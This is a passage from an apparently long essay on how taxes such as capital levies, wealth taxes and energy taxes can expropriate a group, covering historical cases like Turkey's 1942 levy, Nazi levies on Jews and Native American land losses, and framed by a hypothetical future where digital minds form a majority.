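Denmark plans to tax livestock emissions from 2030, about half of which come from the animals' digestion. This is the closest any existing or planned tax comes to a tax on metabolism, though farmers will pay it. The rate will be 300 kroner per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, rising to 750 in 2035. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, a 60 per cent deduction lowers the effective cost to 120 kroner ($18) and later 300 kroner ($44), and the most climate-efficient farms may eventually pay almost nothing. For at least two years, the revenue will go into a fund for the livestock industry's transition.

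For a dairy cow that emits 6 tonnes a year and gives 10,000 litres of milk, the tax would add about 1 cent to the cost of a litre in 2030 and under 3 cents in 2035. Increases this small threaten some farmers more than they threaten anyone's diet. New Zealand withdrew a similar plan after farmers protested, according to *World's first* (newmobility.news, 2024).

The Danish rate could still change before anyone pays it. In November 2026 the country's climate council estimated that the wider farm agreement might fall 1.4 million tonnes short of its 2030 target of 2.2 million. Jyllands-Posten's *Klimarådet foreslår færre husdyr for at nå klimamål i grøn trepart* (2026) reports that the council wants parliament to revisit the tax in 2027 instead of 2032, and to settle the deduction and the rate after 2035. The farm lobby, which helped negotiate the agreement, says it makes no sense to raise the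 tax significantly before it has started.

Barry Walters, an Australian doctor, proposed a "Baby Levy" on families with more than a set number of children, perhaps two, in a letter to the *Medical Journal of Australia* responding to Garry Egger's article on personal carbon trading. Families would pay at least 5,000 Australian dollars at each further birth, and 400 to 800 dollars a year for the child's life. The money would pay for planting four hectares of trees per child to absorb the 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide that an average Australian emitted each year. Walters and Egger (2007), in *Personal carbon trading*, agreed that population control belonged in the debate.

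Over 80 years the levy totals 37,000 to 69,000 dollars, or roughly 27 to 51 dollars per tonne. That is a fairly ordinary carbon price, but a family couldn't reduce the bill by cutting its emissions. If fuel already carried a carbon tax, the family would also pay twice for the same emissions. Another doctor's letter, also headed *Personal carbon trading*, rejected the idea as social engineering, and no government adopted the levy. If such a levy also covered new digital minds, it would mainly limit copying.

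### Allowances and the limit to a pollution tax

Governments already exempt some necessities from tax or subsidize them. Britain charges no value added tax on most basic foods, India's national sales tax exempts salt, and South Africa gives poor households a small amount of free electricity each month.

A tax-free allowance protects humans better than an equal rebate when digital minds use little energy. If each human in the earlier example could use 10,000 kilowatt-hours untaxed, the poor human would owe nothing, no matter how many digital minds there were or how little energy they used. The allowance would cost the government at most 14 per cent of the revenue in the digital society, and this share would shrink as humans became a smaller part of the population. Lawmakers would have to set the allowance in kilowatt-hours, because inflation would erode a fixed sum of money. The allowance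 wouldn't protect humans against rising energy prices, but the income that Korinek and Stiglitz suggested would, because it would grow with those prices.

Digital minds also need energy to stay alive, and could fairly ask for the same allowance. A company could then gain by creating more minds, as it could with a land dividend. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a digital mind's allowance at the amount of energy it needs to keep running, although that would again require agreement on what counts as one mind.

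The environmental case for taxing carbon doesn't depend on who holds power. Burning fuel harms other people by changing the climate, and without a tax the emitter pays nothing for that harm. A carbon tax would charge all emitters, including data centres that burn gas, which gives them a reason to cut emissions wherever it is cheapest. A government can return the revenue to people without weakening that incentive, as long as the payment doesn't depend on how much each person emits.

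This argument also limits the rate, because the tax should not exceed the harm. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. At that price, an average person's food emissions would cost $380 a year, and 17 tonnes would cost $3,230. Without a rebate, such a bill could ruin a poor household but would take only a small part of a large fortune. If farms and power stations stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the carbon tax on what they produce would fall to zero. A digital majority that wanted to keep taxing human energy use would then need another justification, such as scarcity or revenue, and neither would limit the rate to the harm that humans cause.

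## Annual wealth taxes and one-off capital levies

A rich person who consumes little pays little energy tax. An annual wealth tax takes a percentage of everything people own, minus their debts, so they cannot avoid it by living frugally. A capital levy also takes a percentage of existing wealth, but the government announces it as a single, exceptional charge. Annual wealth taxes have mostly stayed near 1 per cent, while capital levies have reached 90 per cent.

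### How a yearly tax wears down a fortune

If returns, spending and tax are all measured as percentages of wealth, a fortune's annual growth rate is the return minus spending and tax. With a return of 5 per cent, spending of 3 per cent and a tax of 4 per cent, the fortune shrinks by 2 per cent a year and halves in about 34 years. Without the tax, it would grow by 2 per cent a year and double in about 35 years.

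This assumes that owners cut their spending as they get poorer. A retired human with $1 million who needs $30,000 a year to live on cannot do that for long. At the same return and tax, half the money is gone in 22 years and all of it in 41.

An annual wealth tax falls hardest on owners of low-yield assets, because it depends on what an asset is worth, not on what it earns. A 2 per cent tax takes a tenth of the income of an investor who earns 20 per cent a year, and all the income of one who earns 2 per cent. At that rate, the heirs to a British farm that earns 1 per cent of its value would owe twice what the farm brings in. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that AI systems may earn more than humans from the same inputs. If so, digital minds could vote for a wealth tax, pay it at the same rate as everyone else, and still grow richer while human owners had to sell.

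Fatih Guvenen and four fellow economists argue that wealth taxes have an advantage over taxes on capital income because they move property to people who use it more productively. This argument works well for a badly run factory but less well for a home, because the home's main return to its owner is a place to live, which isn't recorded as income.

Having wealth without taxable income is not rare. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, examined a sample of Parisian tax returns for a levy that France introduced in 1945. Among the richest tenth of households, a fifth owed the levy but reported no taxable income. Some may have been hiding income.

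### The promise never to do it again

A capital levy could in theory take far more than an annual tax and do less economic harm. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains why by comparing two results about people who work for a time and then live on their savings. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that a government setting taxes before anyone starts work should, under standard assumptions, leave savings untaxed, because a tax would discourage saving. In 1980 Stanley Fischer considered the same people after they had finished saving. A tax can no longer change how much they saved, so the best rate is 100 per cent, with the proceeds shared out.

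Hemel calls these the beginning and the end of history. Actual governments are between the two, with existing fortunes to tax and future savers to reassure. They could try to do both by imposing one large levy and promising never to repeat it, but the same reasoning would justify another levy as soon as people had saved again. If savers see a 4 per cent chance each year of losing half their wealth, their expected loss is 2 per cent a year, and the threat discourages them much as a yearly tax would.

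Under this theory, the only reason to spare existing owners is that seizing their wealth might frighten other savers. That reason would be weaker if a digital majority taxed only biological humans, a case Hemel does not discuss. If digital minds did most of the saving and trusted that no levy would ever apply to them, they would save as much as before. They might be wrong to trust this, since a legislature that had used up human wealth could tax retired ems next.

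A constitution might make the promise more believable. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott suggested in 1977 that workers who control policy might choose a constitution that stops them from expropriating capitalists. Hemel doubts that a constitution's text is enough, because later governments can reinterpret or ignore it. Hemel also argues that very low taxes on capital can alarm savers if those taxes let inequality grow until a seizure becomes politically likely.

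Savers have less reason to expect a second levy if the first one follows an emergency. Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argues that saving need not fall if people know in advance which emergencies justify a levy, can check that one has happened, and know that the government did not cause it. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, contrasts a levy to cover the cost of a world war with Donald Trump's 1999 proposal for one to pay off ordinary federal debt. After a levy to pay off ordinary debt, people could reasonably expect another whenever the debt grew. A digital majority could claim that its own arrival was a one-time event, which might reassure digital savers but would not comfort the humans who paid the levy.

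Governments have often imposed capital levies more than once. Slides by the economist Stefan Bach list German levies in 1913, 1919 and 1949–52, and an annual wealth tax that replaced the 1919 levy in 1923. Italy imposed levies after both world wars and another in 1937. Most of these followed a new war, a new regime or preparations for war, so they are weak evidence that a successful levy tempts a government to repeat it in ordinary times. O'Donovan adds that Ireland and Iceland extended "temporary" wealth taxes after the 2008 financial crisis, but dropped them soon afterwards when voters objected.

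### Levies after the First World War

Several governments tried to pay their First World War debts with capital levies, and most collected far less than planned. *Modernization of the Fiscal System* (Kędrzyński, 2023) compares the results in Italy, Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland.

Italy gave owners time to avoid its capital levy. The draft law of September 1919 proposed rates of 5 to 40 per cent, and foreigners moved most of their property out of the country by the end of the year. When the government promised not to tax foreign deposits in Italian banks, the money returned almost immediately. The final decree of November cut the top rate to 25 per cent and let owners pay over 30 years, which made the levy more like an extra income tax. In April 1920 the government raised the top rate to 50 per cent and shortened the payment period to 20 years for landowners and ten for people whose capital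 was mostly movable. It had hoped to raise 20 billion lire from its package of taxes, and no source suggests that it came close.

Germany's capital levy of December 1919, the *Reichsnotopfer* (national emergency sacrifice), charged 10 to 65 per cent. Owners could pay over 30 years, or 50 if they farmed. Many moved property abroad. The levy supplied almost 20 per cent of the government's budget in 1920, but the law did not adjust the instalments for inflation, and hyperinflation then made the remaining ones worthless. The government had expected 70 to 90 billion marks and received about 15 billion.

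Czechoslovakia did better because it acted before owners could react. In 1919 the new state withdrew the old Austro-Hungarian currency, took a census of wealth, recorded all bank deposits and froze half of them. The levy followed in April 1920, at rates of 1 to 30 per cent for individuals. It raised about 8 per cent of national income, some 60 per cent of the planned sum. Eichengreen counted it as marginally successful and, according to Brassac, noted that it targeted a small German minority. A levy may thus be easiest to collect when most voters do not have to pay it.

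In Hungary, large landowners and small farmers joined forces against a levy, and the government soon repealed it. Poland set low rates of 1.2 to 13 per cent in 1923, but required half of the money to come from farming and forestry. The Polish levy raised about 40 per cent of its target of a billion Swiss francs, and the government replaced the rest with a permanent property tax. The 1923 valuations stayed in force for years, so people who had since lost their property still owed the tax, while people who had grown rich later owed nothing.

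### Japan and West Germany

Kędrzyński observes that levies with very high top rates failed worse than those with moderate ones. Japan is a clear exception. In 1946 and 1947 it charged up to 90 per cent, mainly on the richest 2 or 3 per cent of families, and raised more than 10 per cent of national income in a single year. Few owners evaded the levy. If the government thought an owner had undervalued an asset, it could buy the asset at the declared price, as Taiwan's government later could with land.

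Eichengreen attributes the success of Japan's levy to the American occupation. In a democracy, he argues, property owners delay a levy, which gives them time to move their capital abroad. In Japan, an outside power imposed the tax, so owners could not block it and later governments were not blamed for it. The IMF (2013) relied on this history when it warned that capital levies have rarely raised much revenue.

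West Germany is the main evidence against that conclusion, and O'Donovan and Brassac both note that Eichengreen omitted it. After years of open debate, the West German parliament passed the *Lastenausgleich*, or Equalisation of Burdens, in 1952. Owners whose property had survived the war owed 50 per cent of its value, payable in quarterly instalments until 1979. The money went to refugees and people who had lost their homes to bombing. It also funded housing and loans for a wider group.

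West German owners could do little to avoid the 1952 levy, because the law valued their property as of 21 June 1948, around the date of a currency reform, and controls made it hard to move money abroad. O'Donovan finds no sign of large-scale capital flight. People who became old, disabled, unemployed or poor could have their instalments reduced or delayed. Democracies can therefore run a heavy levy successfully, though O'Donovan warns that post-war controls made this unusually easy. Land cannot be moved abroad, so human landowners would be in much the same position as West Germans were in 1952.

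The table compares levies from both periods. Some of the sums include taxes on wartime gains.

| Levy | Rates on wealth | What it raised |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 | 10–65% | About a fifth of the planned sum |
| Italy, 1919–20 | Up to 50% | Apparently far less than planned |
| Czechoslovakia, 1920 | 1–30% | About 8% of national income |
| Poland, 1923 | 1.2–13% | About 40% of the planned sum |
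| Belgium, 1945 | 5% | 21% of national income |
| France, 1945 | 3–20% | Bills worth 12% of national income |
| Japan, 1946–47 | Up to 90% | More than 10% of national income |
| West Germany, 1952 | 50% | Bills worth about 60% of national income |

### How inflation and instalments lighten a levy

The French and West German figures are what owners owed, and their payments were worth much less. France valued each household's property as if it were an inheritance and let owners pay the levy in four yearly instalments, while prices rose by about 50 per cent a year. Payments came to 2.1 per cent of national income in 1946, 1.2 per cent in 1947 and 0.3 per cent in 1948. Brassac finds no major sales of assets and concludes that most people could treat the levy as an addition to their income tax. Inflation was lower in West Germany, but the economy grew quickly, and payments fell from an average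 of 2.2 per cent of national income in the 1950s to 0.3 per cent in the 1970s.

A hypothetical example separates these effects. An owner with $1 million owes a levy of 50 per cent and can earn 5 per cent a year after inflation. The second column shows how much the owner would have to set aside today to cover every payment if the first were due in a year.

| How the owner pays | Cost today |
|---|---|
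| All at once, now | $500,000 |
| 30 yearly instalments, no inflation | $256,000 |
| 30 yearly instalments, 3% inflation | $185,000 |
| 4 yearly instalments, 50% inflation | $182,000 |
| 30 yearly instalments, 50% inflation | $29,000 |
| 30 yearly instalments with interest at the market rate | $500,000 |

A 50 per cent levy can thus cost owners half of their wealth or less than 3 per cent of it. In a digital economy that doubled every few weeks, a fixed debt would soon become trivial for humans whose own wealth grew at anything like the same pace. A government that wanted to collect the full value would charge interest at the market rate, as in the last row.

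A fixed bill also leaves the owner with the risk that prices fall. If a plot worth $1 million on the valuation date later drops to $400,000, perhaps because data centres move elsewhere, its owner still owes $500,000. The bill for an annual wealth tax would fall along with the price.

### Recent votes on taxing wealth

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' net worth. The California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40 Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers* explains that it applied to anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so moving away after that date would not have avoided the tax. Billionaires could have spread the payment over five years for an extra charge. The tax excluded real estate because, according to the California Budget Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained*, Proposition 13 already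 limits taxes on it.

The union behind California's proposed tax on billionaires' wealth expected it to raise $100 billion. The state's Legislative Analyst predicted tens of billions, and said the state could lose up to $1 billion a year in income tax if billionaires left. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, began cutting ties with California before the vote. But a study described by Fortune (2026) found that even if a quarter of the state's billionaires left, the lost taxes would take a century to add up to $100 billion.

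Voters rejected the tax by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The opponents spent less than 0.4 per cent of what the union hoped to collect, so the campaign was cheap if it changed the result. It may not have, because the state's Democratic governor and several of his party's usual allies also opposed the tax. The vote is still an encouraging precedent for a small group with a lot of money and few votes, as long as voters remain open to persuasion.

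Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on financial assets and, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026), on business holdings and intellectual property. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026) adds that state legislators cannot override the ban but voters can repeal it. Hemel sees this vulnerability to the majority as the weakness of constitutional promises. The union has said it plans to try again in 2028.

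European voters and parliaments have been cautious too. France's National Assembly voted in February 2025 for a minimum tax of 2 per cent a year on fortunes above €100 million, but the Senate rejected it in June and the Assembly voted it down in October. Norway taxes wealth at up to 1.1 per cent a year. Some of its richest residents moved to Switzerland after an increase in 2022, but the Labour government kept the tax and won re-election in September 2025. Swiss cantons also tax wealth every year, mostly at under 1 per cent. In November 2025, 78 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 per cent federal tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs.

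The choice of which assets to tax matters as much as the rate. California's proposal exempted real estate, whereas France replaced its general wealth tax in 2018 with one on real estate alone. If humans owned mostly land and digital minds owned mostly shares, humans would pay almost none of the tax under the Californian rule but almost all of it under the French one, even though neither law would distinguish between human and digital owners.

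### When a levy ruins the people who pay it

A 50 per cent levy can ruin a group if all the owners have to pay at once, because they must then sell at once and prices fall. If the sales push prices down by 40 per cent, an owner whose land was worth $1 million has land worth $600,000, owes $500,000 and keeps $100,000. West Germany avoided this by giving owners almost three decades to pay, and France let companies pay in shares instead of cash. When a levy applies to only one group, members of other groups can buy the property at the reduced prices and gain part of what the payers lose.

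Valuers can have as much influence as legislators. If an asset is valued at three times its true value, a 20 per cent levy takes 60 per cent of what it is really worth. Critics complained that Poland's valuation committees had a great deal of freedom in 1923. Under another Polish levy in 1945, court experts used their independence to lower taxpayers' valuations. An appeal to an independent valuer would protect humans from overvaluation, whatever rate a digital majority chose, if they could appeal before paying.

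Humans could lose almost as much from a levy on everyone as from a levy on themselves alone, depending on who received the money. Suppose humans own $60 of every $100 of wealth but make up 1 per cent of the population. A 50 per cent levy on all owners, paid out equally per head, would leave them with $30.50. A 50 per cent levy on humans alone, paid out the same way, would leave them with $30.30. If the government reserved half of the general levy's revenue for humans, they would have $55.

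## Levies aimed at minorities in Turkey and Nazi Germany

A legislature can aim a capital levy at one group without naming that group in the law. Turkey's parliament did so in 1942 with a general levy, which officials used to charge non-Muslims far more than Muslims. Nazi Germany first used a general tax on emigrants against Jews, and later imposed a levy that named them. The victims made up less than 2 per cent of the population in Turkey and less than 1 per cent in Germany.

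### A Turkish law that mentioned no religion

Turkey stayed neutral for most of the Second World War, but it mobilised about a million men and printed money to pay for them. Özata (2025) reports in *International Repercussions of the Capital Levy* that the currency in circulation had tripled by 1942. Wheat that traders bought for 30 kuruş a kilogram in Konya sold as flour for 200 in Istanbul. The government was short of money, and many people were angry with profiteers.

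Parliament passed the capital tax, or *Varlık Vergisi*, on 11 November 1942, and all 350 deputies who took part voted for it. The text described a one-time levy on people with wealth and extraordinary profits, but it set no rate and did not mention religion. Prime Minister Şükrü Saraçoğlu was more open about its purpose, saying it would "give the Turkish market to the Turks", according to bianet's *Eighty years after Wealth Tax* (2022).

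Much of what historians know about the next steps comes from Faik Ökte, who directed Istanbul's finance office at the time and published a critical memoir in 1951. *The Turkish Capital Tax (Varlik Vergisi)* (Angeletopoulos, 2008) uses the memoir to reconstruct the procedure. On instructions from Ankara, officials marked Muslim taxpayers M and non-Muslims G, for *gayrimüslim*. They later added E for foreigners and D for Dönme, members of a sect whose Jewish ancestors had converted to Islam in the seventeenth century.

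Local boards then estimated each person's income in the previous year. Ağır and Artunç (2017), in *Political Economy, Firm Survival and Entrepreneurship in Turkey*, give the unpublished rule for rich merchants and producers: Muslims owed an eighth of that income, non-Muslims owed half, and Dönme owed a rate in between. Foreigners eventually paid the same rate as Muslims because their consulates protested, but Turkey's own minorities had no embassy to protest for them. The US State Department's *Representations to the Turkish Government on behalf of American interests* lists a telegram from the American ambassador sent four days after the law took effect.

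The boards knew little about what people earned. Ökte recalled two assessors who disagreed over whether to put a man in the 500,000 or the one million lira category, and settled on 750,000. Guesses like this could push the difference well beyond four to one. Suppose a Muslim merchant and a non-Muslim merchant each earned 10,000 lira. The Muslim would owe 1,250. If the board guessed that the non-Muslim earned 30,000, that merchant would owe 15,000, 12 times as much. A foreign reporter at the time estimated that non-Muslims paid 10 to 15 times what Muslims of comparable wealth did.

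bianet puts the rates at about 5 per cent for Muslims, 179 per cent for Jews and 229 per cent for Armenians, and a commonly quoted figure for Greeks is 156 per cent. The article does not explain what these are percentages of, which matters a great deal. Someone with savings can pay 179 per cent of a year's income, but nobody can pay 179 per cent of everything they own.

In the final lists for Istanbul, officials charged 4,195 Muslims 25.6 million lira and 54,377 non-Muslims 289.7 million. The average bill was lower for non-Muslims, at about 5,300 lira compared with 6,100, because officials taxed many non-Muslims who were not rich. Almost 11,000 of them were wage earners, who owed about 630 lira each. The lists had no wage-earner category for Muslims.

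Taxpayers had 15 days to pay in cash, or up to two weeks more with a small surcharge. After a month, officials could send those who still hadn't paid to forced labour, and could seize and auction their property and that of relatives who lived with them. No court could hear an appeal. Taxpayers filed 24,316 petitions, which reduced the total by only about 4 per cent, mostly where officials had made factual errors or taxed someone twice. According to Özata, the bills in Istanbul alone came to almost half of all the currency in circulation, so many owners could raise the cash only by selling in a hurry.

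### Aşkale, and who bought the property

Officials interned 2,057 people for unpaid tax and deported 1,400 of them, almost all non-Muslims, to labour camps. Most went to Aşkale, in the mountains west of Erzurum, to work on the roads. Twenty-one died. The last deportees came home in December 1943.

The government collected 315 million of the 465 million lira it had assessed across the country. Angeletopoulos cites an estimate that non-Muslim citizens paid 53 per cent of this, Muslims 36.5 per cent and foreigners 10.5 per cent. In September 1943 parliament cancelled the debts of small taxpayers such as pedlars, and on 15 March 1944 it abolished the tax. By then the Allies were winning the war and American newspapers had attacked the levy. The repeal wrote off 112.6 million lira, nearly all of it owed by non-Muslims, but people who had already sold their property to pay the tax got nothing back.

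The historian Ayhan Aktar searched Istanbul's property registers for private sales connected with the tax in the first half of 1943. He found sales worth 11.1 million lira, and Muslims were the sellers for less than 1 per cent of that total. Muslim individuals and companies bought 68 per cent, while state enterprises and other public bodies bought 30 per cent. The authorities auctioned another 885 properties for 2.7 million lira. The private sales and auctions together equalled only about 6 per cent of the tax collected in Istanbul, so most of the money must have come from savings, stocks of goods and personal belongings, or from sales that Aktar did not find.

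Özata summarises two historians' defences of the levy. Şevket Süreyya Aydemir thought the war had made it inevitable, and Stanford Shaw argued that these merchants were practically the only people with ready money. That could justify a heavy tax on rich merchants, but not charging a non-Muslim four times as much as a Muslim with the same estimated income. Some officials had also proposed asking more taxpayers to declare their income, which would have reduced guesswork, but the government refused.

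### What happened to non-Muslim firms

Ağır and Artunç traced which businesses survived by digitising the Istanbul Chamber of Commerce's directories for 1929, 1935, 1938, 1941, 1944 and 1950, along with a list of firms from 1926. Turkish law required sole traders and partnerships to trade under an owner's name, so Ağır and Artunç could usually tell whether the owners were Muslim, Greek, Armenian or Jewish. They then compared firms of similar age, size, industry and legal form.

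Between 1935 and 1941, Muslim and non-Muslim firms were about equally likely to survive from one directory to the next. Between 1941 and 1944, non-Muslim firms were 9 percentage points less likely to survive than Muslim firms. The gap was 12 to 16 points among firms that had first appeared in 1929. Fewer non-Muslims started businesses, and the Muslim share of new firms rose from around half to more than 80 per cent in 1944, then fell back by 1950.

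Non-Muslim owners might have put their firms in the names of Muslim friends and taken them back later. To test this, the researchers searched the 1950 directory for the addresses, telephone numbers and surnames of firms that had disappeared after 1941. They found no related firm for 91 per cent of the non-Muslim firms. Unrelated businesses, mostly Muslim-owned, had taken over the premises of 27 per cent.

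These results are strong evidence that the tax closed firms, because the gap opened only when the tax began. They probably understate the damage, because the study had to count Dönme as Muslims and because a firm that stayed open could still have lost most of its capital.

Ağır and Artunç (2019), in *The Wealth Tax of 1942 and the Disappearance of Non-Muslim Enterprises*, the published version of the study, conclude that the tax replaced productive firms with weaker ones and harmed growth. That conclusion is less certain because they infer productivity from survival. By 1950, 63 per cent of the Muslim firms that first appeared in 1944 had disappeared, compared with 12 per cent of the new non-Muslim firms. But the few non-Muslims who dared to open a business just after the levy may have been unusually capable or well funded.

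### Germany's tax on leaving

Germany's flight tax, the *Reichsfluchtsteuer*, predated Nazi rule. After the financial crisis of 1931, the government charged emigrants 25 per cent of their wealth if it exceeded a high threshold, to stop rich people from moving capital abroad. It also introduced exchange controls, so people needed official permission to convert marks into foreign currency.

Ritschl (2019), in *Fiscal Destruction*, describes how the Nazi government turned both measures against Jews. It lowered the threshold, so middle-class emigrants had to pay. From 1934 it put what emigrants had left after tax into blocked accounts and converted only a fraction into foreign currency. If the tax rate is τ and the fraction converted is *q*, an emigrant loses the following share of their wealth:

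1 − (1 − τ)q.

The tax rate stayed at 25 per cent, while the total loss more than doubled in three years:

| Year | Fraction converted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1934 | 80% | 40% |
| 1935 | 35% | 74% |
| 1936 | 19% | 86% |
| 1937 | 10% | 92.5% |

In 1937 an emigrant with 100,000 Reichsmarks paid 25,000 in tax and could take about 7,500 abroad. Ritschl estimates the share emigrants could transfer using all claims on the state's conversion fund, and Jewish emigrants may well have received less.

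Such losses discouraged people from leaving, although the regime officially wanted Jews to emigrate. Those who stayed kept their property at first, but in 1938 the government began to tax that too.

### Registration, levy and confiscation

An order of 26 April 1938 required all Jews with assets worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks to declare them. In November, Nazis across the country attacked Jews and destroyed their businesses and synagogues. On 12 November the government ordered the victims to make an "atonement payment", with a target of a billion Reichsmarks.

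The register made the levy easy to collect. The finance ministry set it at 20 per cent of the assets that people had declared in the spring, payable in four instalments, and warned that it would ask for more if the levy fell short of the target. Taxable assets totalled about 4.5 billion Reichsmarks, so this rate would raise only 900 million. In October 1939 the government added a fifth instalment, which raised the rate to 25 per cent and the yield to about 1.13 billion, not counting Austria. German officials could work out in advance how much each extra percentage point would raise, whereas the Turkish boards had to guess what people earned.

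Tax offices assessed property at its normal market value, even if the owner could not get that price. If a Jewish owner had to sell a shop with a normal value of 100,000 Reichsmarks for 40,000, a 25 per cent levy on the normal value would take 25,000, or 62.5 per cent of what the owner received. The buyer would gain 60,000 and owe none of the levy.

Ordinary officials did most of this work. The Jewish Museum Berlin keeps a letter that the local tax office in Parchim sent to one taxpayer, Helene Gumpert. Some officials went further than their orders. Hamburg's currency office began early on to treat every Jewish emigrant as a suspected capital smuggler, which gave it grounds to seize their assets. Gustav Schlotterer, the young economist behind this practice, was promoted to the economics ministry in Berlin in 1935, and the whole country adopted the practice the next year.

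In November 1941 the government took away the citizenship of Jews who had emigrated and confiscated everything they had left in Germany, including the blocked accounts. The same decree covered Jews who left later, including those the regime was starting to deport to ghettos and killing sites in the east. The state seized the deportees' property as if they had chosen to emigrate.

Ritschl calculates that the state took about two thirds, and at most 70 per cent, of the wealth that Jews had registered in 1938. Owners spent some of the rest or gave it to Jewish poor relief, and private buyers gained what was left by paying far too little for Jewish assets. He finds that Jews had owned roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent of Germany's private capital, not much more than their 0.77 per cent share of the population. He concludes that the proceeds were far too small to explain the Holocaust as a crime committed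 for money.

### The two levies compared

| | Turkey, 1942 | Germany, 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the law | Named no group and no rate | Named Jews; 20%, later 25% |
| Discretion in assessment | Boards guessed people's incomes | Little; owners had declared their assets |
| Deadline | 15 days, in cash | Four instalments, then a fifth |
| Appeal | None to a court | Ritschl mentions none |
| Penalty | Seizure, auction and forced labour | Loss of all assets for breaking currency rules |
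| Who got the property | Mostly Muslim buyers and public bodies | Private buyers at low prices, and the state |

Besides imposing the levy, the Nazi government banned Jews from many kinds of work, forced them to sell their businesses and stopped them from moving their money. An owner with no income and no way to move money could not recover from a levy that a working owner might have paid off. The German levy by itself looks milder on paper, because it had a fixed rate, known values and time to pay, much like West Germany's heavier levy of 1952. Humans would similarly have to add up every tax and restriction they faced to tell whether taxes were expropriating them, because each might look bearable alone.

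Both governments were authoritarian and hostile to the people they taxed. Turkey had a single legal party and a controlled press, and Germany was a dictatorship that went on to murder its Jewish citizens. Their levies show how a state can strip a minority of its property through tax offices, but they are weak evidence of how likely a digital majority would be to do it. A digital society might tax humans heavily with no ill will, and its courts might be independent. Without hostility there would be little reason for labour camps or secret rates, but a very short payment deadline could still ruin owners.

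### Warning signs before the bills

Several signs were public before owners lost their property:

| Sign | When it appeared | Time before the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Germany sharply cut what emigrants could take abroad | 1935 | About three years |
| Germany registered the assets of Jews alone | April 1938 | Seven months |
| Turkish newspapers accused minorities of hoarding | From spring 1942 | About six months |
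| Turkey published a tax law with no rate and no appeal | November 1942 | A few weeks before the bills |

Ökte's former economics professor noticed the last of these on the day the law appeared. He telephoned Ökte to say that the newspapers must have printed an incomplete text. When Ökte told him it was complete, he asked whether they had all gone mad.

Some of these signs also appear where no expropriation follows. Many governments attacked profiteers during the war, and Britain took 100 per cent of excess profits without singling out a minority. Exchange controls and asset registers are common, and Czechoslovakia's register before its 1920 levy covered everyone. A register or a press campaign against profiteers is more alarming when it targets only one group. In Germany, newspapers printed estimates of Jewish wealth as high as 20 billion Reichsmarks, about three times what Ritschl considers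 plausible. In a digital society, humans could actually own a large share of the wealth, which would make a levy on them more tempting.

The most useful signs came early, while people could still act on them, but even then acting was expensive. A German Jew who saw the danger in 1935 and emigrated lost about three quarters of their wealth. If digital minds governed everywhere, biological humans might not be able to leave at all, so they would have to defend their legal rights or find political allies.

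A register of humans would be hard to avoid in any case. A dividend or tax-free energy allowance reserved for biological humans would require an official list of who is human, and a later government could use that list to decide whom to tax. Lawmakers could keep it separate from property records, so that no single office held both. This would slow a hostile government but might not stop it. Some seventy years after Turkey's levy, Ağır and Artunç could sort thousands of Istanbul's business owners by religion using little more than their names.

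## Taxes that separated colonised peoples from their land

The Turkish and German levies were special taxes that officials used against minorities. In the United States, many Native Americans lost land to the same county property tax that their neighbours paid, after officials ended the federal exemption for their land. Colonial governments in Africa instead taxed huts and people, and most taxpayers raised the money by selling their labour, crops or cattle.

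### Land that nobody could tax or sell

The General Allotment Act of 1887, often called the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations that tribes held in common into plots for individual members. The head of a family usually got 160 acres. The government kept legal title to each plot in trust for 25 years. During that time the owner could not sell or mortgage the land, and the state could not tax it. The owner would then receive a fee patent, a deed that gave full ownership. The government could buy any land left over and open it to settlers.

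Trust status resembles the human "reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz imagined, except that it prevented the land from being taxed as well as sold. It was vulnerable because the officials who ran the trust could end it.

The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior issue a fee patent early to any owner who seemed "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". The land then became taxable, and the owner could mortgage or sell it. In *Bordeaux v. Hunt* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota recounts that the secretary at first granted patents only to owners who applied, but stopped requiring applications in 1916.

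The Indian Office's local agents decided whether and when to convert a plot to full ownership, according to *Bureaucratic discretion in policy implementation*, a study in the journal *Public Choice*. One agent thought the test of competence was flawed. Owners could use trust land as freely as any other land, the agent reasoned, so anyone who asked to start paying tax on it was probably not competent.

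### From tax bill to mortgage to sale

From 1906 to 1920 the Indian Office converted 4.2 million acres to full ownership through over 32,000 fee patents, about 10,000 of them forced on owners who had not consented (McMillen 2025, *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*). More than half of the patents date from 1917 to 1920. In April 1917 the commissioner, Cato Sells, announced that everyone with half or less Indian ancestry would get a patent, whether they wanted one or not. Some owners were away fighting in the First World War when their patents were issued. An agent in California expected so much anger that he kept the plan secret.

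What followed was usually a debt trap:

1. The agent reported the patent to the county, which began to charge tax even if the owner had refused the document.
2. The owner had little cash and mortgaged the land to pay.
3. The next tax bill arrived along with the interest on the mortgage. Some owners at the Kiowa agency in Oklahoma faced interest of 18 per cent a year, which doubles a debt in just over four years.
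4. The owner sold the land to clear the debts, or lost it to the lender or in a tax sale.

A Kiowa woman named Tsomah described this in a statement she signed with her thumbprint in 1928. She had not wanted the patent, had no money for the tax and owed other debts, so she had to sell. At Pine Ridge in South Dakota, the superintendent told Peter Dillon that refusing the patent would make no difference, because the land would eventually be sold if the tax went unpaid. A Citizen Potawatomi man learned only in 1926 that he had lost his land over unpaid taxes. Nobody had told him about the patent, which by then was nearly ten years old.

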